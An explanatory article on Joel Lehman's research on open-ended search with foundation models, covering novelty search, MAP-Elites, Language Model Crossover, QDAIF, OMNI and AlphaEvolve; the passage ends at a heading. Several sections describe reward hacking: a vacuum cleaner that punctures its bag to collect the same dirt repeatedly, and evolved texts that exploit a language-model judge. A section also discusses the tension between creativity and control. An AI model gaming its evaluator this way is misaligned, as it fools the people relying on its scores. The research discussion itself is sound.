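# Joel Lehman's work on foundation models and open-ended search: Language Model Crossover, QDAIF and OMNI

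## What problem do Lehman's foundation-model papers try to solve?

Joel Lehman is a machine learning researcher who works on open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed final goal. Biological evolution is the usual example. In 2023 Lehman co-authored three papers that put foundation models inside search algorithms with open-ended aims. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. In these papers, foundation models do work that researchers had mostly done by writing formulas. Lehman's earliest research already dealt with the problems of those formulas.

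That research was on novelty search, an algorithm that Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first described in 2008. It became the subject of Lehman's 2012 dissertation, *Evolution Through The Search For Novelty*, which Stanley advised. The two then wrote a popular book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, about what such algorithms imply for how people and societies achieve things. According to the Stochastic Labs biography *Joel Lehman*, he was a founding member of Uber AI Labs and later co-led the Open-Endedness team at OpenAI. He now works in Stanley's team at Lila Sciences, which builds AI-run laboratories. The company describes the team in *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026).

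### Evolutionary algorithms and novelty search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes variants of them and retains the better ones. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains its terms, which come from biology. Each candidate has a genome, a description that the algorithm can alter, such as the connection weights of a robot's neural network. Mutation changes a genome at random. Crossover combines parts of two parents' genomes into a new one. A fitness function gives each candidate a score, called its fitness, and fitter candidates usually leave more offspring. The algorithm doesn't need a theory of why one candidate beats another, so engineers use it where they can try a design in a simulator but have no equation to solve.

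The weak point is the fitness function. Suppose the aim is to evolve a robot that gets through a maze, and fitness is closeness to the exit. A robot that drives into a dead end right beside the exit scores well. Robots that start on the only route that works, which first leads away from the exit, score badly and die out. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive and compare them to a Chinese finger trap, which you escape by first pushing your fingers together. They argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to say in advance which intermediate steps deserve a reward.

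Their remedy was to drop the goal. In the interview *Joel Lehman, OpenAI*, by Qiu and Albrecht, Lehman puts the idea as a question: can you sometimes reach an objective sooner by not trying to reach it? Novelty search runs an ordinary evolutionary algorithm but replaces fitness with a score for how far a candidate's behaviour lies from behaviours already found. For a candidate x the score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

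where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier novelties, and dist is a measure of difference that the experimenter picks. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was simply the spot where it ended up. A robot stuck in a corner where many others had got stuck scored close to zero. One that stopped somewhere new scored high and bred, whether or not it was any nearer to the exit.

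On a hard maze with deceptive dead ends, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs. When the same algorithm rewarded closeness to the exit instead, it succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, about the same as the 4 of 40 with random fitness values.

Much of novelty search's success in the maze depended on the outer walls. Inside them, a robot can keep reaching new places only by getting better at steering around obstacles. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the walls, so that robots could drive off into the empty space outside, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 2. A robot that drives off at a slightly different angle from the last one counts as new under the formula, and there are endless angles, so robots can keep doing new things without learning anything about mazes.

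Novelty search did worse in the open maze because robots could easily behave in new ways that did not help solve the maze. Another experiment suggests that the size of the space was not to blame. In the walled maze, each robot was described by 200 positions along its route, or 400 numbers in all, and novelty search still solved the maze with no significant loss in performance.

One way to deal with trivial novelty is to have a person judge which results are interesting. Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his students built in 2007, shows visitors an array of images and breeds variants of the ones they click. Stanley once clicked on something like an alien face and several generations later had a racecar, according to Lila Sciences. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) noted that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted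 domains" and combined it with human selection like Picbreeder's. The drawback is that this method needs a person to make selections.

### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

Novelty search also has no way to prefer the better of two candidates of the same kind. Quality-diversity search adds one. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) defines its aim as a collection of solutions that are as different from one another as possible and each as good as possible for its kind. A researcher at Lila explains it with restaurants. An ordinary optimiser looking for the best restaurant in San Francisco returns the one with the highest reviews, while a quality-diversity algorithm might return the highest-rated restaurant at each price point in each neighbourhood.

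MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced, is a widely used method of this type and a very simple one. The user chooses a measure of quality and a few features in which solutions should differ. For robot designs, quality might be speed, and the features height and weight. Cutting each feature into ranges gives a grid, called the archive, in which one cell stands for tall heavy robots, another for tall light ones, and so on. The search then runs like this:

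1. Generate a batch of random candidates, measure the quality and features of each, and put each in the cell that matches its features. Where several land in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a variant of its occupant by mutation, crossover or both.
3. Measure the variant's quality and its features, which determine its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, or its occupant scores lower than the variant, store the variant there. Otherwise discard it.
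5. Go back to step 2 until time or computing budget runs out.

A heavy robot therefore never has to outrun a light one to be kept. Keeping both short and tall robots also helps the search, because an excellent tall robot may well descend from a short one that a search for tall robots alone would have thrown out. Some cells stay empty, either because a robot of that height and weight is physically impossible or because the search never finds one.

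To compare algorithms of this type, researchers use the QD score, the sum of the quality values of the best solution in every filled cell. Empty cells count as zero. Here is an illustration with invented numbers and an archive of four cells:

| Event | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Cell D | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.6 | empty | empty | 1.5 |
| A candidate of quality 0.4 arrives for cell C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | empty | 1.9 |
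| A candidate of quality 0.5 arrives for cell B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | empty | 1.9 |

The algorithm keeps the 0.4 candidate because nothing else occupies its cell. It discards the 0.5 candidate, despite its higher quality, because cell B already holds a 0.6 candidate.

The QD score is reliable only if both of the measurements it is based on are sound. If a near-copy of cell A's occupant were placed in cell D because of a faulty measure of variety, the score would rise by about 0.9, but the collection would be no more varied. Even with sound measurements, a full grid can contain many poor solutions. In three of their 20 runs with one version of MAP-Elites on an easy maze, Pugh and colleagues found every cell filled but scores of roughly 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000, because many cells held robots that drove around inside the main trap.

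The choice of features matters as much. On two harder mazes, searches for variety in where robots ended up were better at finding the exit than plain fitness search, while searches for variety only in the directions robots faced were worse. Someone had to know enough about mazes to pick the right feature.

### The formulas and what goes wrong with them

A person setting up an open-ended search has to specify how to make variants and how to measure their quality and variety. If the search is for an agent that keeps learning new tasks, it also needs a rule for choosing which task is worth learning next. All of this is feasible for robots in mazes, but it quickly gets hard for stories, program code or an open-ended world of tasks.

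Random variation works poorly on text. Flipping a random bit in a string of ones and zeros produces another valid string, but changing a random letter in a sentence usually produces a misspelling. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) points out that traditional mutation and crossover don't explicitly model what good candidates have in common, and that the usual alternative is to design special operators for each domain. Quality and variety are also hard to measure. A simulator can supply a robot's mass, but nobody has a robust formula for whether a story is closer to romance or to horror. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), or QDAIF, uses examples of this kind.

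Interestingness may be the hardest of these problems. Something is interesting, in this sense, if a person would judge it both new and worth pursuing. One existing approach steers an agent towards tasks on which its success rate is changing. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) object in *OMNI* that such an agent could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations, because every arrangement is learnable and the agent does make progress on it.

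Even when someone manages to write a formula, the search can exploit it. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The corresponding term in AI is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to capture. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might learn to puncture its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt repeatedly. The maze without walls is another example. Distance between end points was a sensible measure of novelty until a search could keep increasing it by moving farther across endless empty ground.

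The three 2023 papers propose the same way around this problem. People often write about what they find good, similar or interesting, and a model trained on enough of that writing may have absorbed some of their judgements. If so, a researcher can ask the model in plain words whether something is good or interesting, instead of defining those qualities. Zhang and colleagues quote Justice Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it" to describe the human ability they hope to borrow. The argument for variation is slightly different and relies on pattern completion. When a model trained to continue text is given a few examples of something, it tends to produce another of the same sort.

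The proposal depends on what a model has learned in training, so it could work for one kind of judgement and fail for another. Goodhart's law also still applies, because a search can in principle exploit a model's judgement just as it exploits a formula. But the proposal does provide a measure for domains that had none, and perhaps one that is harder to satisfy with trivial differences.

### Creativity and control

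Lehman had worried about how to steer open-ended search before any of these papers. In a 2020 paper, he, Ecoffet and Clune argued that creativity and control conflict in such searches. In ordinary machine learning, the designer can specify the goal fairly directly, for example by rewarding a classifier for accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer sets up incentives and hopes that they lead somewhere good, which they compared to regulating an economy or allocating research funds. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. Agents that learn make the designer's control even less direct, because they can acquire drives of their own. Humans, for example, acquired hunger and sexual desire from evolution but then invented birth control, which lets them have sex without reproducing.

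The paper gives evidence both for and against people's ability to steer such a process. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia wrecked local ecologies and didn't solve the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing whether MAP-Elites can fill a list of desirable cells with good solutions without ever finding a good solution for a cell on a forbidden list. They acknowledge that they offer few confident recommendations.

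*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) takes up the same tension and adds that guidance that suits a system early on may stop working as the system changes, so someone has to keep revising it. *OMNI* cites the 2020 paper in its opening sentence, which makes the hoped-for gains from more powerful AI conditional on first solving the problems of safety and existential risk.

The 2020 paper also comes close to the later proposal. It suggests that human oversight might make open-ended search safer, but that people are too expensive to consult at every step, so it would be worth testing whether learned models of human preferences could guide the search instead. Three years later, *Language Model Crossover* used a foundation model to produce candidates, *QDAIF* used one to judge the quality and variety of candidates, and *OMNI* used one to decide which tasks were interesting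 enough to learn next.

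## How can a language model make new candidates out of old ones?

Lehman's first method for this worked on one candidate at a time. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), he, Jonathan Gordon and colleagues used a language model as the mutation step of an evolutionary algorithm. The model received a program and returned an altered version. Because it had been trained on large amounts of human-written code, it tended to make changes a programmer might make. The programs described Sodaracers, simulated two-dimensional robots made of joints and muscles, and a MAP-Elites archive kept the best robot for each combination of height, width and mass. Some versions of the mutation step told the model in words to change the program, and others used a model trained specifically to make edits.

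Language Model Crossover (LMX) shows an ordinary language model several existing candidates, one after another, and treats whatever the model writes next as their offspring. Meyerson and colleagues, with Lehman as last author, rely on few-shot prompting, in which a model continues the pattern set by the examples in its prompt. LMX therefore needs neither special training nor an instruction to make a change. The same few lines of code can vary equations, sentences or programs, because only the examples change.

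### The LMX loop

The basic algorithm goes like this:

1. Start with a population of n candidates written as text.
2. Pick a few of them at random as parents and list them in a prompt, for example one per line.
3. Let the model continue the list.
4. Split the continuation into separate candidates and throw away any that aren't valid.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are n new candidates. Add them to the population, then use the fitness function to cut it back to n.
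6. Return to step 2 with the surviving population.

For example, suppose the parents are the binary strings 110111, 111101 and 011111. A model that continues this list might write 111011, which is valid, new and similar to its parents. Nobody has told the model that a candidate has six characters or that only ones and zeros are allowed.

Meyerson and colleagues ran this test with an 800-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family and treated the first three lines of each continuation as offspring. The share of valid strings approached 100% as they added parents. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, because with five the model more often copied one of them. Offspring also resembled their parents. When every parent was one change away from 111111, the offspring were significantly closer to that string than to 000000, and the reverse held for parents near 000000.

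Evolution has to make progress as well as produce offspring that resemble their parents, so the researchers tested LMX on OneMax, a standard toy problem in which fitness is the number of ones in a string. With ten-bit strings and a population of ten, LMX found the all-ones string in 16 of 20 runs. Classical one-point crossover, which joins the start of one parent to the end of another, found it in all 20, though the population's average fitness was higher with LMX. The classical version also flipped each bit with a 10% chance, which may explain both results. Random flips damage many good strings, but they can also introduce a one where every parent has a zero.

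### Why a list of parents can work as a probability model

An estimation-of-distribution algorithm fits a probability model to the good candidates found so far and draws new candidates from that model instead of using crossover. The simplest kind, for strings of bits, counts how often each position holds a one. If three of four good strings begin with a one, each new string has a 0.75 probability of beginning with a one.

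Meyerson and colleagues prove that LMX and a selection step are enough to define an algorithm of this type. Suppose the prompt lists the whole population. Given that prompt, the language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so it supplies a distribution over new candidates. Call this distribution D at step t. The algorithm draws more than n candidates from it, keeps the best n and lists those in a new prompt, which gives the next distribution:

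Dₜ₊₁ = α(S(β(Dₜ)))

Here β draws candidates, S selects among them, and α builds the next distribution by writing the prompt and running the model. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms have this same form. But the proof holds however poor the model is, even if it ignores its prompt, so experiments have to test whether LMX captures what the parents have in common.

The experiment used six-bit strings again. For each position, the researchers picked a random probability that the bit would be a one, then generated parents from those probabilities. They compared the bit frequencies in the parents with the probabilities that the language model gave for each next bit. The average gap shrank as the number of parents grew, which is good evidence that the model was tracking the parents' statistics, at least for short strings. But their main experiments used only a few parents per prompt to save computation,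 so the match there would be looser.

The order of the parents also matters, which it wouldn't in a simple estimation-of-distribution algorithm. When the researchers sorted parents from fewest ones to most, the offspring had more ones than when they used the reverse order. That makes sense for a model that continues patterns, since the next item in a rising list should be higher still. Users can sort parents to push the search towards fitter candidates with little extra effort, but the order can also distort an experiment. In the Sodarace tests, reordering the same parent programs sometimes changed the share of valid offspring by more than 50%. The researchers randomised or averaged over the order in their main experiments.

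### Equations, sentences, images and robots

The other four experiments applied LMX to things that are harder to vary. One was symbolic regression, which looks for a short formula that fits a set of data. Meyerson and colleagues chose a dataset with two input variables and no known underlying formula, so the model couldn't recall the answer. Each prompt contained a one-line description of the task and seven parent formulas. The model was Galactica, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on a large body of scientific papers. A run of 5,000 generations took about 100 hours on one graphics processor.

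Over ten runs, LMX with Galactica reached higher overall fitness than gplearn, a popular tool for the same task, and produced shorter formulas. A Pythia model of nearly the same size did worse than both. Giving gplearn the same starting formulas as LMX didn't improve it, so a better starting population doesn't fully explain LMX's result. Compared with published results from specialised methods, LMX was in the middle of the range of best trade-offs between accuracy and length. Language Model Crossover does not claim to beat those methods, which had a fixed computing budget on ordinary processors, while LMX used a graphics processor. The experiment also used only one dataset.

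In the sentence experiment, LMX had to make three gloomy quotations more cheerful while changing them as little as possible. One neural network scored how positive each sentence was, and another measured its distance from the original. A MAP-Elites archive kept the most positive sentence in each of 30 distance ranges. A control made the same number of offspring, 2,500, using only the three original quotations as parents. In ten runs per quotation, LMX got significantly higher QD scores than the control, so returning good offspring to the prompt helped.

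Some of the results were what the researchers wanted. A line of Homer Simpson's about never trying became "Kids, you tried your best. The lesson is, you always succeed", and its positivity score rose from 0.021 to 0.886. Others scored higher without becoming more positive. Gore Vidal's remark that a little something in him dies whenever a friend succeeds scored 0.389, but the variant "When a friend succeeds, I die a little" scored 0.892. Farther from the originals, the search often found repetitive praise that scored close to 1. LMX produced variety as intended, but the positivity score could not reliably distinguish cheerful sentences from ones that merely contained positive words.

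For images, the candidates were prompts for Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into pictures, and fitness was how red, green or blue the picture was. LMX did substantially better than one-point crossover across nine runs per method. But when the researchers removed the sentence describing the task from the top of LMX's prompt, it did about as well as one-point crossover. Splicing parents with one-point crossover works unusually well here because Stable Diffusion copes well with garbled text. Runs that used the description without any parents soon stopped improving and ended up behind prompts picked at random from a human-written collection.

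The Sodarace experiment again used the robots from the 2022 paper. LMX prompted code models of 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters with one, two or three parent programs. Fitness was the distance a robot travelled in one second of simulated time. More parents generally filled more cells of the archive and raised the QD score. With the largest model, roughly 30% of the offspring were valid robots. Each prompt ended with the opening line of a new function, and when the researchers left that line out, prompts with a single parent produced no valid robots.

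A 30% success rate is workable when a simulator can reject failures in seconds, but it wastes most of the model's output, whereas traditional operators can be designed to guarantee valid offspring. Meyerson and colleagues also warn that LMX can't handle candidates too long for the model's prompt, is likely to do poorly on material unlike the training data, and doesn't solve old problems of evolutionary search, such as a population settling too early on one kind of solution. Two further theorems in the paper show that LMX could in principle imitate any genetic operator, but they prove only that a suitable model or prompt exists, not that an ordinary model given a plain list of parents will behave that way.

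### Do better models make better offspring?

Language Model Crossover argues that LMX should improve as language models do, because it uses the skill that training improves, predicting what comes next. The paper tests this with eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on nine-bit strings. Larger models generally produced more valid strings and more new ones. In Sodarace, the largest code model likewise found fitter and more varied robots than the smaller ones. Size isn't the only factor, since Galactica and Pythia models of almost equal size, trained on different text, performed differently on equations.

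These results come from fairly small models in a few domains. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) raise a more basic doubt about whether a network that performs better must also have a better-organised internal picture of the world. This matters for variation because making a good new version of something depends on knowing which of its features belong together.

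Their main example is a picture of a skull that visitors to Picbreeder bred. A small neural network generates the picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. The researchers trained a second network of the same design to reproduce the skull using stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. The two pictures are effectively identical, but the networks build them very differently. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the evolved network and persists, whereas it appears only at the output of the trained one.

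Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas in the trained network it smears the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, in which the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces and things that ought to be independent interfere with each other.

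They suspect that language models have the same flaw. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. It might have acquired one general method of adding, or just seen enough examples to cover the gaps, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. They expect any remaining flaws to do the most damage at the edges of human knowledge, where training examples are scarce.

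The skull is a striking demonstration, but the experiment was very different from LMX. It used tiny networks that had each learned one image, and it altered their weights, whereas LMX leaves the weights alone and changes the prompt. The language-model examples are few and come from old models, and Kumar and colleagues accept that larger and more varied training data might fix the problem. Still, their argument undermines the assumption that a model that scores higher on tests will make better variants of anything. The scaling results support that assumption for short strings and simple robots, but offer little evidence about material that the model has hardly seen.

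### AlphaEvolve and later systems

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known later system to use a language model for variation. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop similar to LMX's. A database holds programs and their scores. At each step, the system picks one program to improve and several others as inspiration, puts them in a prompt, and asks a language model for changes. It applies the changes, runs the new program and stores it with its score. The database draws on MAP-Elites and on island models, which evolve several populations side by side.

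AlphaEvolve's prompts include instructions, background and the scores of earlier programs, and the model usually edits one specified program instead of writing the next item in a list. This resembles the mutation in *Evolution through Large Models*, except that the prompt also contains several examples, as in LMX. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of the system's work on mathematics, also calls the model's step "mutation".

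Novikov and colleagues credit *Evolution through Large Models* as earlier work of this kind, but their discussion of related research doesn't mention LMX. They present AlphaEvolve mainly as an extension of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that evolved single Python functions. Meyerson and colleagues call FunSearch's approach "LMX-like" and note that it sorted parents by fitness. This resemblance doesn't show that DeepMind got the idea from LMX.

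AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method needs 49, and this was the first improvement on it in 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also discovered a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

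Novikov and colleagues also switched off parts of AlphaEvolve to see what each contributed. When they kept giving the model the same starting program instead of its earlier finds, results got worse on both problems they tried. This agrees with the sentence experiment in the LMX paper, where new parents worked better than a fixed set. Using only a small language model also made results worse on the one problem where they tested it. The expectation that variation improves with the model therefore held for AlphaEvolve, which uses detailed prompts and long programs, but not for FunSearch, which had gained nothing from larger models.

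AlphaEvolve's discoveries lie at the edge of knowledge, but they don't refute Kumar and colleagues. The system can succeed even if its model often varies programs clumsily, because it can generate thousands of programs and discard the bad ones. This requires a reliable way to recognise good programs.

That test is usually a function that a person writes and a computer runs. For matrix multiplication, the function rounds the numbers in each proposed solution to whole or half numbers before checking it, so that an approximate solution can't pass as exact. AlphaEvolve can also ask a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but Novikov and colleagues say they haven't optimised the system for this. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to software for computing on encrypted data. There too, the system compiles and scores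 each new piece of code, and returns only the top-ranked correct programs to the database.

Other developers have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that also evolves programs in islands and can run on freely available models. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. In direct comparisons with equal budgets, it did better than two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9. The second comparison is fairer because the first compares new runs with figures DeepMind reported under its own conditions.

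Google now offers AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers, according to Tamulevičius, an engineer at the company. Running code makes a score repeatable, but someone still has to decide what the code should measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. A program could check those solutions, but there is no such program for a poem or a story, so QDAIF, which uses LMX to write its candidates, also uses a language model to score them.

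## Can a language model judge writing well enough to guide a search?

QDAIF runs the MAP-Elites loop on writing, using a language model to score each text's quality and determine its position in the archive. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Herbie Bradley, Lehman and colleagues tested it on opinion pieces, very short stories and poems. Lehman, the last author, helped start the project and advised on it.

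### How QDAIF works

For the stories, the researchers wanted pieces about a suspicious spy and a rich politician that ranged from horror to romance. Their archive had 20 cells along that axis. The search goes like this:

1. Write three seed stories by hand. In one of them, a spy called Dave turns up at a politician's party in star-shaped glasses. Use these as the first parents for LMX, and put the offspring in the archive.
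2. After 50 iterations, start taking parents from the archive instead, three at a time. A model with 13 billion parameters writes each new story.
3. Ask a second model, with 70 billion parameters, whether the result is a high-quality short story with both characters in it, "yes" or "no". The question mentions good flow and an interesting plot, and rules out repetition, titles and web addresses.
4. Ask the second model whether the genre is "horror" or "romance".
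5. Keep or discard the story by the usual MAP-Elites rule, and return to step 2.

The researchers compute the quality score from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", because a bare answer would allow only two scores. If "yes" is nearly certain, the score is close to 1. They place the story on the axis between horror and romance in the same way, using the probabilities of "horror" and "romance".

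One story from the search is about a spy, Nora, and a politician, Harry, who are secretly in love. Nora finds a letter Harry wrote to her and decides to reveal her feelings. The story had a quality score of 0.99 and occupied the last cell at the romance end. The other numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the prompt lists three archived stories, including one in which Harry and Nora only try to uncover each other's secrets, and the first model continues the list with the love story. The second model then gives "romance" a probability of 0.997, which places the story in the last cell, covering 0.995 to 1. The love story replaces the cell's current occupant and can become a parent if the occupant's quality is 0.93, but it is discarded if the occupant's quality is 0.995.

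The last cell is so narrow because a model's probabilities don't change evenly as a text changes, so the researchers gave the cells uneven widths. The two middle cells cover 0.2 to 0.8, while the four nearest each end are only 0.005 wide. For opinions, uneven cells gave a significantly higher QD score than equal ones. For story genre, equal cells scored higher, although the uneven ones produced more extreme stories, such as one whose villain plans to make a stew from the politician's organs. Someone therefore has to adjust the grid for each new question.

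### The experiments with opinions and stories

The researchers compared QDAIF with four simpler methods. The first prompted the model repeatedly with the same three seed texts, and the second also shuffled their order. The third added every output to the pool of possible parents. The fourth kept only the 100 outputs with the highest quality scores, so it used AI feedback on quality but not on variety. Each method ran for 2,000 iterations with five random seeds. The model wrote opinions about eating vegetables, and stories that were sorted by genre, by ending (happy or tragic), or by both.

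QDAIF got significantly higher QD scores than all four methods on every task. The method that kept only the highest-quality outputs did not significantly beat the fixed prompt, and its later texts tended to repeat the same phrases and styles. The researchers also built a version of Lehman's novelty search that used AI feedback to measure novelty. With a minimum quality score added, it came close to QDAIF by the end of the runs on the two-axis stories, but its results varied more.

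These scores aren't enough to establish whether the writing was good, because the same model guided QDAIF's search and scored the final collections. QDAIF was therefore optimising the measure that the researchers used to compare the methods.

For that reason, the human study matters more. Six raters, all co-authors or colleagues, read the texts without knowing which method had produced them. For each method and task, they saw five texts from different parts of the archive. Two people rated each text from 1 to 5 and assigned it to either end of the axis or a neutral category. The human QD score combines the ratings for every category that the raters recognised, with a maximum of 1.

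| Task | Fixed prompt: human QD score | QDAIF: human QD score | Fixed prompt: quality | QDAIF: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 1.000 | 0.617 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Stories by genre | 0.650 | 0.767 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Stories by ending | 0.650 | 0.933 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Average | 0.767 | 0.772 | 4.133 | 3.900 |

On average, QDAIF had almost no lead in quality-diversity and was behind on quality. It lost badly on opinions but won on both kinds of story. With only five texts per method and task, though, one or two bad ones can change the result a lot. Shuffling the seed texts scored 0.861 on story genre, better than QDAIF, but only 0.500 on endings. The ratings may also have favoured the fixed prompt, because its outputs sometimes copied whole passages from the seeds and the raters judged flow, plot, repetition and relevance, none of which would penalise copying.

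The wording of the quality question probably explains much of the opinion result. For opinions, the model was asked only whether the text was about someone's liking for vegetables and their reasons. One opinion stated three times in a row that vegetables are a great source of vitamins A and K but a little boring, and it scored 0.99. Human raters marked down this repetition, but the model had not been told to look for it.

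The model did better at sorting texts into categories. It agreed with a human rater 73% of the time, as often as two raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same end of the axis, the model agreed with them 95% of the time.

### Poems and programs

The poetry test used GPT-4, then a leading model, to write the poems, rate them from 1 to 10 and classify them. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres and five tones. Starting from a three-line poem about green fields, QDAIF repeatedly asked GPT-4 to write a new poem inspired by an archived one but different in genre and tone. It reached a QD score of 130 after 200 iterations. Asking GPT-4 for 200 poems scored 76, and having it rewrite the original poem every time scored 99.

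QDAIF still left some cells empty, including those for limericks. The researchers then tried a guided version, which picks a genre and tone at random and asks for a rewrite of that type. This filled the gaps, but asking GPT-4 directly for a poem of a random type, with no evolution, did about as well. Most of the benefit on this task therefore seems to come from naming the type of poem wanted. The guided version did better than direct requests with an older release of GPT-4, and rewriting lets users keep imagery from their own poem.

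The human study did not cover the poems, and GPT-4 sometimes judged them oddly. It classified one three-line poem as a romantic sonnet, though sonnets normally have fourteen lines, and gave it 7 out of 10.

A small programming test gives better evidence of variety, because the researchers could count the algorithms used. The task was to sort a list without Python's built-in sorting functions. When they asked GPT-4 for 100 solutions, 95 used bubble sort, a simple method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items. With QDAIF, 53 of 100 used other algorithms. About as many solutions were correct, 77 against 78. The archive's axes were readability and efficiency, so the search did not directly reward different algorithms. However, QDAIF's prompt asked for a different approach from the parent program's, and the test covered only one problem.

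### Reward hacking in text

Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts scored well by exploiting the model's judgement. Human ratings rose with the model's quality score over most of the scale, but the correlation disappeared between 0.995 and 1. This is a serious problem for MAP-Elites, which always keeps the higher-scoring of two competing texts. A text scoring 0.998 replaces one scoring 0.996 even if readers would see no improvement or would prefer the old one.

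Some of the high scores are hard to defend. In one test with a different axis, a spy story that ended with the title *The Spy Who Came In From the Cold* and the name of its author, John le Carré, scored 0.99, even though the quality question had specifically ruled out titles.

When the search started without hand-written seeds, the human QD score fell from 0.772 to 0.383, while the model's QD scores stayed roughly the same. Opinion pieces from the unseeded runs kept phrases such as "Here is a random opinion piece", and stories had stray titles. The seeds had apparently kept the search among texts that the model could judge reasonably well.

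The model's scores could also miss real improvements. When the researchers used larger models to write stories, average human ratings rose from 3.43 to 3.60 with 30 billion parameters and 4.03 with 70 billion. The QD score showed no such trend and was lowest with the largest model.

Instead of asking a language model questions, a search can score quality by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Here, a text scored higher the closer its embedding was to that of the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", so the search produced texts very similar to that phrase. In four matched comparisons, human raters gave the embedding versions average quality ratings of 1.3 to 2.3, against 1.7 to 4.3 for AI feedback. AI feedback was rated higher in all four, though each average came from only five texts.

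The researchers proposed two remedies but tested neither. Developers could use human preferences to train judges that detect texts written to exploit them, or a search could combine several models in the hope that they make different mistakes. That seems less likely if the models learned from similar data.

### Choosing the axes of variety

QDAIF searches only for the kinds of variety that someone has specified. If the axis is genre, the search doesn't reward variety in narration, such as a switch to first person. When the researchers used the axis "hero spy" to "hero politician", some stories left out the character who wasn't the hero, although the stories were supposed to be about the relationship between the two.

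*QDAIF* suggests asking a model which differences people would care about, an idea taken from *OMNI*. In a partial test, the researchers started a search with one axis and added a second halfway through. The QD score came close to that of a search that used both axes from the beginning, so the algorithm can take on a new axis midway, but people had chosen both axes in advance.

*GENIE* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can suggest suitable features. It prompts a model ten times for the important features of creative writing and groups the answers. The resulting features are setting, plot, characterisation, mood, point of view, language and theme, which closely match a list that researchers had already drawn up. GENIE measures how novel a story is on each feature but does not use the features to run a search.

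Axes can also come from comparisons that people make. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, with Lehman again as last author, show a person three items and ask which of the last two is more similar to the first. They then train a projection that turns each item into a point z with a few coordinates. If the person chooses the second item, training reduces

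max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is the distance between two points and m is a fixed margin. The result is zero once the third item is farther from the first than the second is, by at least m. Each coordinate then serves as an axis of the archive. Nobody has to name it. The researchers retrain the projection during the search, because comparisons between poor early solutions may say little about the better ones that come later.

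On a robot-arm task, this method got a QD score of 72.5, compared with 74.8 when it was given the correct axes and 54.5 when it learned the axes only once, at the start. These scores count every solution found during the search. Counting only the final archive, the method scored 56.4 and the version with the correct axes scored 74.8, so the method found varied solutions but did not always keep them. In this test too, a formula replaced the person and answered each comparison using the arm's true position.

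For images, the comparisons came from a model trained on human similarity judgements. Ding and colleagues asked 50 people to compare the results with the best of an equal number of ordinary Stable Diffusion images, without saying which was which. For prompts with a single subject, 58.4% preferred the new method's images and 31.9% the ordinary ones. Two thirds found the new images more varied. This study is more convincing than QDAIF's human study, which used colleagues as raters, but it is not evidence about writing.

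### Do models still give similar answers?

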